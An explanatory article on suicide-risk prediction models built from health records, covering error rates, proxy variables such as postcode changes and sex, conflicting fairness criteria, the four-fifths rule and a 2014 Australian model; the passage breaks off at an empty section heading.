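# Fairness and proxy variables in suicide-risk prediction: postcode changes, sex and socioeconomic markers

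## How suicide-risk models work and how their errors are counted

Suicide-risk prediction models are statistical formulas that estimate how likely a patient is to attempt suicide, or to die by suicide, within a set period. Hospitals and health insurers run them on records they already keep and use the results to decide whom to contact or assess. Besides diagnoses and prescriptions, the models use social facts such as a patient's sex, how often the patient has moved home, neighbourhood income and type of insurance. These facts can make predictions more accurate, but they can also lead a model to miss more people, or raise more false alarms, in one group than in another. Fairness researchers try to measure these differences and work out which of them matter.

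The case for automated prediction starts with the chances health services miss to identify patients at risk of suicide. Between 50% and 80% of people who die by suicide had contact with a health service in the year before, according to *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026). Yet clinicians who rely on the traditional risk factors do little better than guessing when they try to identify these patients (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*).

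### From the health record to a score

The predictors come from the electronic health record, which holds a patient's diagnoses, visits, prescriptions and personal details. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Mental Health Research Network, a consortium of American health systems, built models that several of its members later tried out. The network's researchers began with almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients. For each visit they assembled a pool of 313 variables going back up to five years. These covered age, sex and neighbourhood income, psychiatric and substance-use diagnoses, earlier attempts and injuries, hospital and emergency care, psychiatric drugs, and answers to a nine-question depression form, the PHQ-9. The pool also included many interaction terms,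 which apply only when two facts are both true, such as being male and having a diagnosis of depression.

A regression program then compares visits that were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days with visits that were not, and gives each predictor a weight. The network used LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. The model uses the remaining weights to calculate a score for each new visit, which is the predicted probability of an attempt. A predictor's weight reflects its association with attempts in past records, whether or not it helps cause them.

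More complex methods have added little. Shortreed and colleagues used more than 1,400 predictors from 60 months of records in neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The best combination ranked visits only slightly better than a regression with about 100 predictors.

Models differ in what they score and how far ahead they predict. The network's models score a visit for risk over the next 90 days. The Vanderbilt University Medical Center model described in VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) estimates a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. A Dutch algorithm for hospitalised patients with severe mental illness, described in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), also predicts one month ahead, and its inputs include how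 the patient's care is financed and the patient's social contacts. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) compared windows of 7 to 365 days for predicting suicide deaths in Maryland.

All of these depend on what somebody wrote down, and a bereavement or a bad week may leave no trace in the record. A team at Harvard avoids this problem by surveying high-risk people on their smartphones. FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) reports that the team forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they occurred. That method needs people whom clinicians already know to be at risk and who answer the questions, whereas a record-based model can cover everyone who has a record.

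### What a flag leads to

A risk score has no effect until a health system chooses a threshold above which it flags patients. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes two pilots. One Kaiser Permanente clinic in Washington state flagged patients in the top 5% of risk who had an upcoming appointment. The flag prompted the clinician to conduct a structured suicide-risk interview, the Columbia scale, even with patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on the depression form. HealthPartners, an insurer and care provider in Minnesota and Wisconsin, ran the model monthly within a case-management programme, and its case managers phoned members in the top 2.5%.

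Ordinary suicide-prevention care follows the call or interview. At Kaiser Permanente's clinics in the Northwest, this includes caring contacts, cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning, in which patient and clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to call (*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, 2025).

Clinicians often don't hold the interview that a flag calls for. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) examined what clinicians in Washington did when the model put the 90-day risk of an attempt at 3% or more. Among flagged patients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts, for whom an older routine already called for the interview, 54 of 57 had one. Among those who reported few such thoughts or none, for whom only the flag called for it, 10 of 75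 had one. Clinicians at the same health system describe in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* how hard it was to fit the interview into a short visit alongside the patient's own concerns.

### A worked example

*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) tested the network's suicide-attempt model on 1.4 million mental health visits by about 255,000 patients in one year at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. The local records differed, so the researchers had to leave out the census data on neighbourhoods and merge some race and insurance categories. No clinician saw the scores, and the researchers estimated what would have happened if the system had flagged the 5% of visits with the highest scores.

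Every visit then falls into one of four categories. The table scales the study's published rates to 10,000 visits, assuming the threshold flags exactly 500 of them.

| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt within 90 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 (true positives) | 468 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 45 (false negatives) | 9,455 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 77 | 9,923 | 10,000 |

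The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, here 77 in 10,000, or about 0.77%. (The paper gives 0.6%, which is the number of patients who made an attempt divided by the number of visits.) Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flagged, here 32 of 77, or 41.3% before the counts were rounded. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the model flagged, here 468 of 9,923, or 4.7%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome followed, here 32 of 500, or 6.4%. Formal fairness criteria compare measures like these between groups.

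Out of 100 flagged visits, about 6 are followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days and about 94 are not. The model also does not flag 59 of every 100 visits that are followed by an attempt. It is still useful, because the risk after a flagged visit is about eight times the average.

These figures count visits, not people. The median patient made 11 visits in the year, so one person can be flagged many times, and a single attempt can be counted several times if several visits fall in the 90 days before it. At the top-5% threshold, the region's clinicians would have faced a median of 162 flagged visits a day, or 2 a day if only each patient's first visit were counted.

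Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. With the threshold at the top 1%, Northern California's daily median fell from 162 to 14. At the same threshold, Shortreed and colleagues' best model had a PPV of 11.1% in their own data from seven systems, but its sensitivity was only 18.2%.

AUC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Northern California figure was 0.82. Because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, it can barely change while the errors change greatly. Kitchen and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of suicide deaths and living patients, and another with all the living patients in the same hospital data included. They then flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. AUC was similar, at 0.897 for the first model and 0.913 for the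 second, but PPV rose from 1.4% to 70.8% and sensitivity fell from 79.1% to 14.0%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. In the 1% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk, the simplest of the regressions that Shortreed and colleagues tested predicted that attempts would follow 14.9% of visits on average, but they followed 10.4%. This kind of error doesn't affect a rule such as "flag the top 5%", which uses only the ranking. But a threshold set at a specific predicted risk, like the 3% in Washington, will flag too many people if predictions near it are too high. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found a calibration check for only 15.

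### Why most flags are false alarms

The low PPV follows from the base rate. In symbols,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

In Northern California, the model flagged 41.3% of visits before an attempt and 4.7% of other visits. But the other visits were almost 130 times as numerous, so most flagged visits were false positives. Kitchen and colleagues cite the extreme case of a model that catches 99% of the people who die by suicide and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. If 20 people in 100,000 die by suicide, that model would have a PPV of about 2%.

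Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found that the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate was between 6.5 and 9.9. They then calculated the PPV that a ratio of 10 would give over one year at different base rates. PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population (base rate 0.01%), 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (base rate 2%), and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment (base rate 16%).

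A high PPV may therefore be due more to how common the outcome is among the patients than to the model. Peña-Gómez and colleagues report that 8.5% of their Catalan patients had a recorded attempt or died by suicide during a study period of more than six years (2,604 attempts and 160 deaths). Their best model had a sensitivity of 86% and a PPV of 58%. At the base rate of the Northern California visits, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a PPV of about 10%.

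The two large reviews of 2025 reach opposite conclusions from such numbers. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues counter this kind of pessimism by arguing that the models rank patients about as well as accepted models in heart disease do, with a median AUC of 0.81 when researchers tested them on new data. Both can be right, because a model that ranks patients well still produces mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. Whether a PPV of 6% is good enough depends on what happens after a patient is flagged, since it may justify a phone call but could not justify an involuntary admission.

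### What each error costs the patient

A patient with a false negative result misses the extra help that a flag would have brought. How much the patient loses depends on what other care is in place, since a clinician at a mental health visit may notice the danger without a flag. It also depends on whether the extra help works, which Kline-Simon and colleagues call uncertain. The loss is greater where services ration care by risk label. Spittal and colleagues note that hospitals typically give less intensive aftercare to patients labelled low risk.

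Developers tend to treat a miss as the more serious error. Peña-Gómez and colleagues tuned their model to avoid misses and left clinicians to rule out the false alarms afterwards. That is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a conversation with the patient.

Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 people at three health systems about suicide-risk models. Most liked the idea, and 50 found it acceptable for the health system to contact patients at risk. But 13 feared that the contact could bring on anxiety or suicidal thoughts, and 13 feared coercive treatment or legal consequences, with one person in both groups. Some in the second group had been hospitalised involuntarily or had police check on them at home. One interviewee worried about being refused insurance, and an earlier survey by members of the same team recorded worries about stigma.

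The evidence on the first fear is reassuring. A research review cited by Yarborough and colleagues found that asking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, and nobody they interviewed reported getting worse after a call. The fear of coercion is harder to dismiss. The pilots did not tell patients that a model had flagged them, so the interviews could not show how people react to learning this. The researchers recommend tracking psychiatric admissions once such models are in use.

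False alarms can also harm patients other than those wrongly flagged. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a flag based on long-standing diagnoses will persist after treatment has worked, and that clinicians who tire of such alerts may ignore an important one.

### Proxy variables

A proxy variable is a recorded fact that stands in for something unrecorded. Suicide-risk models use three kinds of proxy, and each can fail in a different way.

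Some predictors stand in for an unmeasured cause. An Australian model, for instance, uses changes of postcode as a proxy for unstable housing. The proxy is imprecise, because people also move for good reasons and some lose their housing without a new address being recorded. Measuring the cause directly can improve predictions. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* (2026) covers 4,661 patients who came to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. Adding psychosocial factors from clinicians' written notes to a model built on clinical data improved its predictions, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor.

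Other proxies stand in for a group. Neighbourhood income and type of insurance are deprivation markers, predictors that reflect poverty or disadvantage, and a model that uses them can treat patients differently by class even though the record has no field for class. Sex can likewise still affect predictions after a developer deletes it, wherever men and women receive different diagnoses and prescriptions. A single predictor, such as type of insurance, may reflect both a patient's class and how easily the patient can get care, which plausibly affects risk. Its weight in the formula does not separate the two.

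The outcome can also be a proxy, because a model meant to predict suicide attempts usually learns from diagnosis codes entered afterwards. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020) chose codes that expert clinicians, reading the full records, confirmed as attempts more than 70% of the time, so up to three in ten coded attempts could be wrong. Attempts that never came to a clinician's notice have no code at all. A person with such an attempt is counted as a false positive if the model flagged them and as a true negative if it did not. The 41.3% from Northern California is therefore a share of recorded attempts. If clinicians record attempts less completely in one group than in another, an error known as label bias, a model's measured sensitivity can be equal in both groups even though it misses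 more people in one of them.

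## The fairness criteria and why they conflict

A fairness criterion for a risk model is a rule that some measure of the model's performance should be equal in different groups of patients. Most of these measures, such as sensitivity and PPV, have already been defined, and here they are calculated separately for each group. Each criterion seems reasonable by itself, but no realistic model can meet all of them when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, as death by suicide is more common among men than among women.

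In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that the patient had the outcome, F = 1 means that the model flagged the patient, R is the predicted risk, and a and b are two groups. So Pr(F = 1 | Y = 1, a) is the probability that the model flagged a patient in group a who had the outcome.

### Six criteria

Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group:

Pr(F = 1 | a) = Pr(F = 1 | b)

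Demographic parity protects a group's share of whatever follows from being flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on scores that predict reoffending, considers it suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal selection rates. It has few defenders in medicine. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A model can satisfy demographic parity while picking the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 men and 100 of 100,000 women die by suicide. A model that flagged exactly those 400 people would fail demographic parity. To pass while still flagging all 400, it would have to flag 200 more women who would not die by suicide.

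Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity:

Pr(F = 1 | Y = 1, a) = Pr(F = 1 | Y = 1, b)

Equal opportunity is meant to protect people who will have the outcome from being missed more often because of their group. Hardt and colleagues proposed it with decisions such as lending in mind, where people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In suicide prevention, patients who will attempt suicide should have the same chance of being flagged, provided that being flagged leads to help.

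Equalised odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

Pr(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) = Pr(F = 1 | Y = 0, b)

This also protects people who will not have the outcome from a greater chance of a false alarm. Hardt and colleagues proposed this criterion too, and Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, prefer it to demographic parity for clinical models. The best-known use of the idea is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk.

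COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, answered that its score satisfied equal PPV, which statisticians also call predictive parity:

Pr(Y = 1 | F = 1, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | F = 1, b)

Equal PPV means that a clinician who sees a flag can assume the same average risk whichever group the patient belongs to.

Calibration within groups extends this to every level of predicted risk:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, g) = r, for every risk r and every group g

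Other critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS on this ground. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain the appeal of calibration. If a predicted risk of 5% meant 8% for men and 2% for women, a clinician would have good reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, put calibration first among their requirements but add that it isn't enough. A model that gave every patient their group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless, so they also ask that the model separate cases from non-cases about equally well in each group, which AUC can measure.

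Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV across groups. PPV averages risk over everyone above the threshold, and most flagged patients in one group may be just above it while many in another are far above it.

Net benefit differs from the other five because it measures how much good a model does. If t is the predicted risk at which an intervention becomes worth offering, and N is the number of people, then

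net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − [t ÷ (1 − t)] × (false positives ÷ N)

The fraction t ÷ (1 − t) is the weight of one false alarm relative to reaching one person who would have died. When t is 1%, the fraction is 1/99, so reaching one such person offsets 99 false alarms.

This formula cannot fairly compare groups with different base rates. If nobody receives any help, net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more deaths is plainly worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this:

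subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the group's base rate and λ is the share of the harm the intervention prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody has the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. The proposal is to judge a model by how much it raises the score of the worst-off group.

The paper tests this measure on a diabetes model, using records of 477,558 people. With no prevention programme, white people scored 9,801 out of 10,000 and Asian people 9,380. Offering a lifestyle programme to everyone with a predicted risk above 15% raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Offering it to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 but left both groups worse off than with no programme. This illustrates the paper's main objection to criteria that require equality, which is that a developer can satisfy them by "levelling down" the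 better-served group. For suicide prevention, the measure's weak point is λ, because nobody has a firm estimate of how many attempts are prevented by the help that follows a flag.

### The impossibility result

The conflict between equal PPV and equalised odds follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model flags sensitivity × p × N of the people who have the outcome. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

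FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

This is the earlier formula for PPV, rearranged. Chouldechova showed that if two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first is not.

The constructed example in the table uses the same 100,000 men and 100,000 women as before. The third column shows the results if the model's sensitivity in women stays the same but its false positive rate in women changes to match the men's. The net benefit calculation uses 1% as the risk at which help is worth offering.

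| | Men | Women | Women, at the men's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| People flagged | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,932 |
| True positives | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| False positives | 5,880 | 1,960 | 5,892 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Net benefit per 100,000 | 61 | 20 | −20 |

With sensitivity and PPV equal, a man who will not die by suicide is three times as likely to be flagged as a woman who will not. Raising the women's false positive rate to 5.9% would satisfy equalised odds, but it would add almost 4,000 false alarms, identify no more of the women who will die by suicide, and cut the PPV in women to about 0.7%. Net benefit for women would become negative, and men would gain nothing. A better model for men would not remove the conflict either. If it cut their false positive rate to 2.0%,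 matching the women's, at the same sensitivity, their PPV would rise to 5.8%, against 2% for women.

The first two columns are also harder to achieve than they look, because a model with equal PPV and equal sensitivity must be much better at telling cases from non-cases in the group where the outcome is rarer. The ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is about 7 in men, which is typical of published models, but about 20 in women, which is twice the top of the range that the large 2025 review of machine-learning studies found.

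Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider calibration within groups together with two further conditions. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. When a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate, so

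p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives p = x ÷ (1 + x − y)

Two groups with the same x and the same y must therefore have the same p, unless the model gives 0 to everyone without the outcome and 1 to everyone with it. So all three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to scores that human experts assign.

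Which group gets more false alarms depends on the outcome the model predicts. In the seven American health systems that Shortreed and colleagues studied, death by suicide occurred within 90 days of 0.036% of men's mental health visits and 0.015% of women's. Suicide attempts, fatal or not, followed 0.55% of men's visits and 0.71% of women's. If sensitivity and PPV were equal for both sexes, then by the formula above the false positive rate would be 2.4 times as high in men for a model that predicts deaths, and 1.3 times as high in women for a model that predicts attempts.

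### What AUC hides

Auditors often compare AUC between groups because it needs no threshold. It can mislead in two ways.

AUC tends to be lower within a group than in the whole population when group membership itself predicts the outcome. AUC compares pairs made up of one case and one non-case. In the constructed population, half of these pairs consist of a man and a woman, and in three quarters of those mixed pairs the man is the one who died. A formula that used only sex would rank those pairs correctly and have an AUC of 0.625. Among men alone or women alone, its AUC would be 0.5, because every patient would have the same predicted risk. Shortreed and colleagues warn that this drop should be expected, though it holds only on average. Their best model of attempts had an AUC of 0.858 overall, 0.843 in men and 0.865 in women. A fair audit compares the groups with each other and ignores the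 overall AUC.

More seriously, groups with equal AUCs can have very different sensitivity at the threshold a hospital uses. Suppose a model is calibrated for both men and women, with an AUC of 0.82 in each group. Suppose also that predicted risks, expressed as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width for cases and non-cases. The table compares the results of two ways of flagging about 6,500 people in the constructed population under these assumptions.

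| | One threshold of 1% | Thresholds of 1.4% for men and 0.5% for women |
|---|---|---|
| Men flagged | 5,770 | 3,290 |
| Women flagged | 760 | 3,240 |
| Sensitivity in men | 39% (116 of 300) | 29% (87 of 300) |
| Sensitivity in women | 13% (13 of 100) | 29% (29 of 100) |
| PPV in men | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| PPV in women | 1.7% | 0.9% |

With a single threshold of 1%, the model's sensitivity (the share of people who will die by suicide that it flags) is three times as high for men as for women. The model ranks risk as accurately among women as among men, but women's predicted risks are lower because their actual risks are lower, so fewer women reach the threshold. Separate thresholds for each sex equalise sensitivity, but if the total number of flags stays the same, they reduce the number of people correctly flagged from 129 to 116.

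The separate thresholds also satisfy equalised odds, since the false positive rate is 3.2% in both sexes, and the underlying scores are still calibrated. Petersen and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a single set of scores meeting all the conditions at once but still allows calibrated scores to produce flags with equal error rates. The separate thresholds do not give equal PPV.

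The separate thresholds also come very close to demographic parity, flagging 3.3% of men and 3.2% of women. This will happen with any rare outcome, because almost everybody is a non-case and the false positive rate is therefore nearly equal to the flagging rate. A realistic suicide model that satisfies equalised odds will also approximately satisfy demographic parity.

Some developers try to train the model itself to have equal error rates across groups. Pfohl and colleagues tried this in 2019 for heart disease, using the records of about 250,000 Stanford patients. They trained a second network to predict a patient's group from the risk score and the outcome, and penalised the risk model when those predictions were accurate. The share of cases missed became almost the same for both sexes, but AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.743, and to 0.694 when they equalised by age. When they equalised by race,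 the differences in false positive rate grew. In a later paper, reviewed in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and others concluded that such training typically does not improve net benefit, and recommended adjusting thresholds afterwards instead.

A fairness remedy can look successful on one measure and harmful on another. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on a model that predicts death in intensive care. One, which gives some patients more weight in training, brought false positive rates close to zero in every group and kept AUC high, but median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell from roughly 70% or more to between 15% and 45%.

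### Ratios, differences and the four-fifths rule

Audits report the gap between two groups either as a difference, the higher rate minus the lower, or as a ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher. For rare outcomes, the difference can look small even when the ratio is far from 1. In the first constructed example, the false positive rates of 5.9% and 2.0% differ by 3.9 percentage points, but their ratio is 0.33.

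A ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. The model flagged 6% of men and 2% of women, a ratio of 0.33. It left 94% of men and 98% of women unflagged, a ratio of 0.96. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the measure therefore involves a value judgement, because somebody must decide which result is the good one. The good result is obvious in hiring, but a flag for suicide risk may be welcome or unwelcome depending on what follows.

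Many audits treat a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. This threshold, known as the "four-fifths rule", comes from American employment practice. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Civil Service Commission, Department of Labor and Department of Justice issued joint guidance on hiring tests (*Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978). The rule compares the rates at which an employer selects people of each race, sex or ethnic group. If a group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally take that as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

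The agencies meant this as a rough guide for their own enforcement. Watkins and colleagues note that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that an employer can still defend a practice as necessary to the business. Computer scientists turned the rule into a general fairness metric in 2015, and it spread through software packages. One package, Aequitas, applied the 0.8 cut-off to measures that are not in the guidelines, such as the false positive rate.

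The rule has since lost much of its official backing in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of employment law, including these guidelines, is unconstitutional. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected to take final action in November to rescind its part of them. These changes don't directly affect hospitals, which the rule never covered. The 0.8 threshold also never had a medical basis. If a model's sensitivity is 40% in one group and 32% in another, the ratio is 0.8, and the model misses 8 more of every 100 people who will die in the second group than in the first. Whether that is acceptable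 depends on what a flag would have done for them.

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports an "equalized odds ratio" that is only the ratio of sensitivities, which tests equal opportunity. A test of equalised odds must also compare false positive rates, for instance by reporting the worse of the two ratios. In the first constructed example, the sensitivity ratio is a perfect 1.0 but the false positive ratio is 0.33, so a reader who saw only the sensitivity ratio, labelled as equalised odds, would wrongly think the model had passed.

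### Too few events to tell

All these comparisons depend on how many people in each group had the outcome, and that number is often very small even in huge datasets. Shortreed and colleagues had almost 14 million mental health visits for their models of suicide death, but could not calculate confidence intervals for AUC among American Indian, Black or Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The rates they publish imply that the mental health test data held about ten or fewer visits followed by a death in each of those groups. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* covers 16,835 patients, with 37 deaths and 324 patients who had a recorded attempt. One of Josselyn and colleagues' two test sets contained one Black patient with an attempt, and the other contained twelve.

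A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit the data reasonably well. The table uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples. The measured sensitivity in the table is kept as close to 40% as possible.

| People with the outcome | Flagged | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
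| 12 | 5 | 42% | 19% to 68% |
| 37 | 15 | 41% | 26% to 57% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 300 | 120 | 40% | 35% to 46% |

The top row matches a real case. Al Noman and colleagues found a sensitivity of 40% for Black women whose insurance was neither Medicaid nor Medicare, and 94% for Black women on Medicare. The first figure is based on five deaths (interval 12% to 77%) and the second on eighteen (74% to 99%). The intervals just overlap, so the gap may be real, but its size is very uncertain. Reporting only the combined figure for all Black patients, 80.5%, would have hidden the gap. Splitting patients into smaller groups can reveal such differences, but it leaves fewer events in each group to confirm them.

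The four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 40% in every group, and an auditor compares a group containing 12 cases with one so large that its sensitivity is known exactly. The ratio of the lower sensitivity to the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance about 38% of the time. With 100 cases, this will still happen about 6% of the time. When there are few cases, a pass is no more informative than a failure. Counting visits instead of people overstates the amount of independent data.

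Petersen and colleagues recommend publishing each group's figure with a confidence interval, rather than a single ratio or difference between groups, so that clinicians can see how uncertain each figure is. They also warn that the standard measures of calibration error come out higher in small groups even when the model is equally well calibrated for every group. An auditor who relies on such a measure may therefore wrongly conclude that the model is biased against a minority.

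### Offering help and using force

The right fairness criterion depends on what happens after the model flags someone. If a flag leads to a phone call or a longer conversation, the main injustice to avoid is missing at-risk people in one group more often than in another. Sensitivity in each group then matters most, but calibration should be checked first, because a model that underestimates risk in one group will needlessly miss people in that group. A higher false positive rate in men matters much less, since it means more men receive an unneeded call.

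That doesn't mean sensitivity must be equal. When staff can make only so many calls, equal sensitivity means passing over some men to call women at lower risk, and in the constructed example staff find 13 fewer people. A health system might accept finding fewer people, for example because it believes that women's attempts are under-recorded or that women respond better to the help, but it should first know how many fewer. Subgroup net benefit is a good way to work out this loss, which is sometimes small. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening with scans for only 3% of people. The choice of thresholds changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000, and the benefit to the whole population by no more than 0.8.

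The false positive rate is central when a flag may lead to a police visit or an involuntary admission. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, innocent members of one group receive an average extra penalty, relative to those of the other group, equal to the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If every flag in the first constructed example led to three days' detention, then among people who would not have died, men would be detained on average 0.12 days longer than women. This small average difference would arise from detaining 5,880 men and 1,960 women unnecessarily, for three days each. Equal PPV matters here too, because the state should need equally strong evidence to detain a person from any group.

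But equal error rates do not by themselves justify detaining people. At a PPV of 2%, 49 of every 50 people detained would not have died. Detaining 3,900 more women to match the men's rate would satisfy equalised odds, but just as many men would be detained. Shortreed and colleagues rule out relying on these models for involuntary psychiatric holds. They add that the harm of an intervention can differ between groups, and give police "wellness" checks as an example. Two groups with the same false positive rate may therefore be harmed unequally by false alarms.

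## Postcode changes as a sign of unstable housing

Residential instability means moving home often or being forced to move, and it includes periods without a home. Hospitals seldom record it, but they do record addresses, and the 2014 Australian model uses postcode changes as a proxy for it. Its developers published enough detail to show how a postcode change enters the formula, how little it predicts by itself, and why it might work differently for men and women.

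### The Barwon Health study

In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, Tran, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 7,399 patients aged 10 or over whom clinicians at Barwon Health had assessed for suicide risk between April 2009 and March 2012. Barwon Health runs the main hospital of Greater Geelong, a region of about 350,000 people in Victoria, Australia. The researchers picked one assessment at random for each patient and tried to predict what happened over the next 30, 60, 90 and 180 days.

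The researchers counted events in each patient's record, including changes of postcode, over five periods before the assessment: the last 3 months, 3 to 6 months, 6 to 12 months, 12 to 24 months and 24 to 48 months. This meant a recent move could count differently from an old one. The method gave 5,322 candidate predictors, and the researchers kept the 202 that occurred more than four times among at-risk patients.

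They sorted outcomes into low, moderate and high risk and fitted a LASSO version of ordinal regression, which predicts ranked classes. Their version gives each class its own weights, so a fact can count towards high risk without counting towards moderate risk. The model then combines the predicted probabilities into one score between 0 and 2:

score = Pr(moderate) + 2 × Pr(high)

A patient with a 10% chance of a moderate-risk event and a 5% chance of a high-risk one scores 0.20, the same as a patient with a 20% chance of a moderate-risk event and no chance of a high-risk one.

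The team built the model on 4,911 patients and tested it on the other 2,488. For high-risk events within 90 days, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for clinicians who rated the same patients using an 18-item checklist. At a false positive rate of 3%, the model's sensitivity was 28% and the clinicians' was 8%. The test group had about 50 high-risk patients, so the model identified roughly 14 of them and the clinicians roughly 4. Raising the model's sensitivity to 70% increased its false positive rate to 28%, which at this base rate gives a PPV of about 5%.

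The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage over clinicians. The researchers set the strength of the LASSO penalty so that results in the two groups of patients were similar, so the test patients influenced the model. Clinicians also plan care according to the risk they see, and if that care prevented some attempts, their correct warnings would be counted as false alarms. The same kind of regression, using the 18 checklist items and demographic facts, also outperformed the clinicians' overall rating. Some of the model's advantage therefore came from how it combined facts, not only from the extra facts in the health record.

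### An outcome built from diagnosis codes

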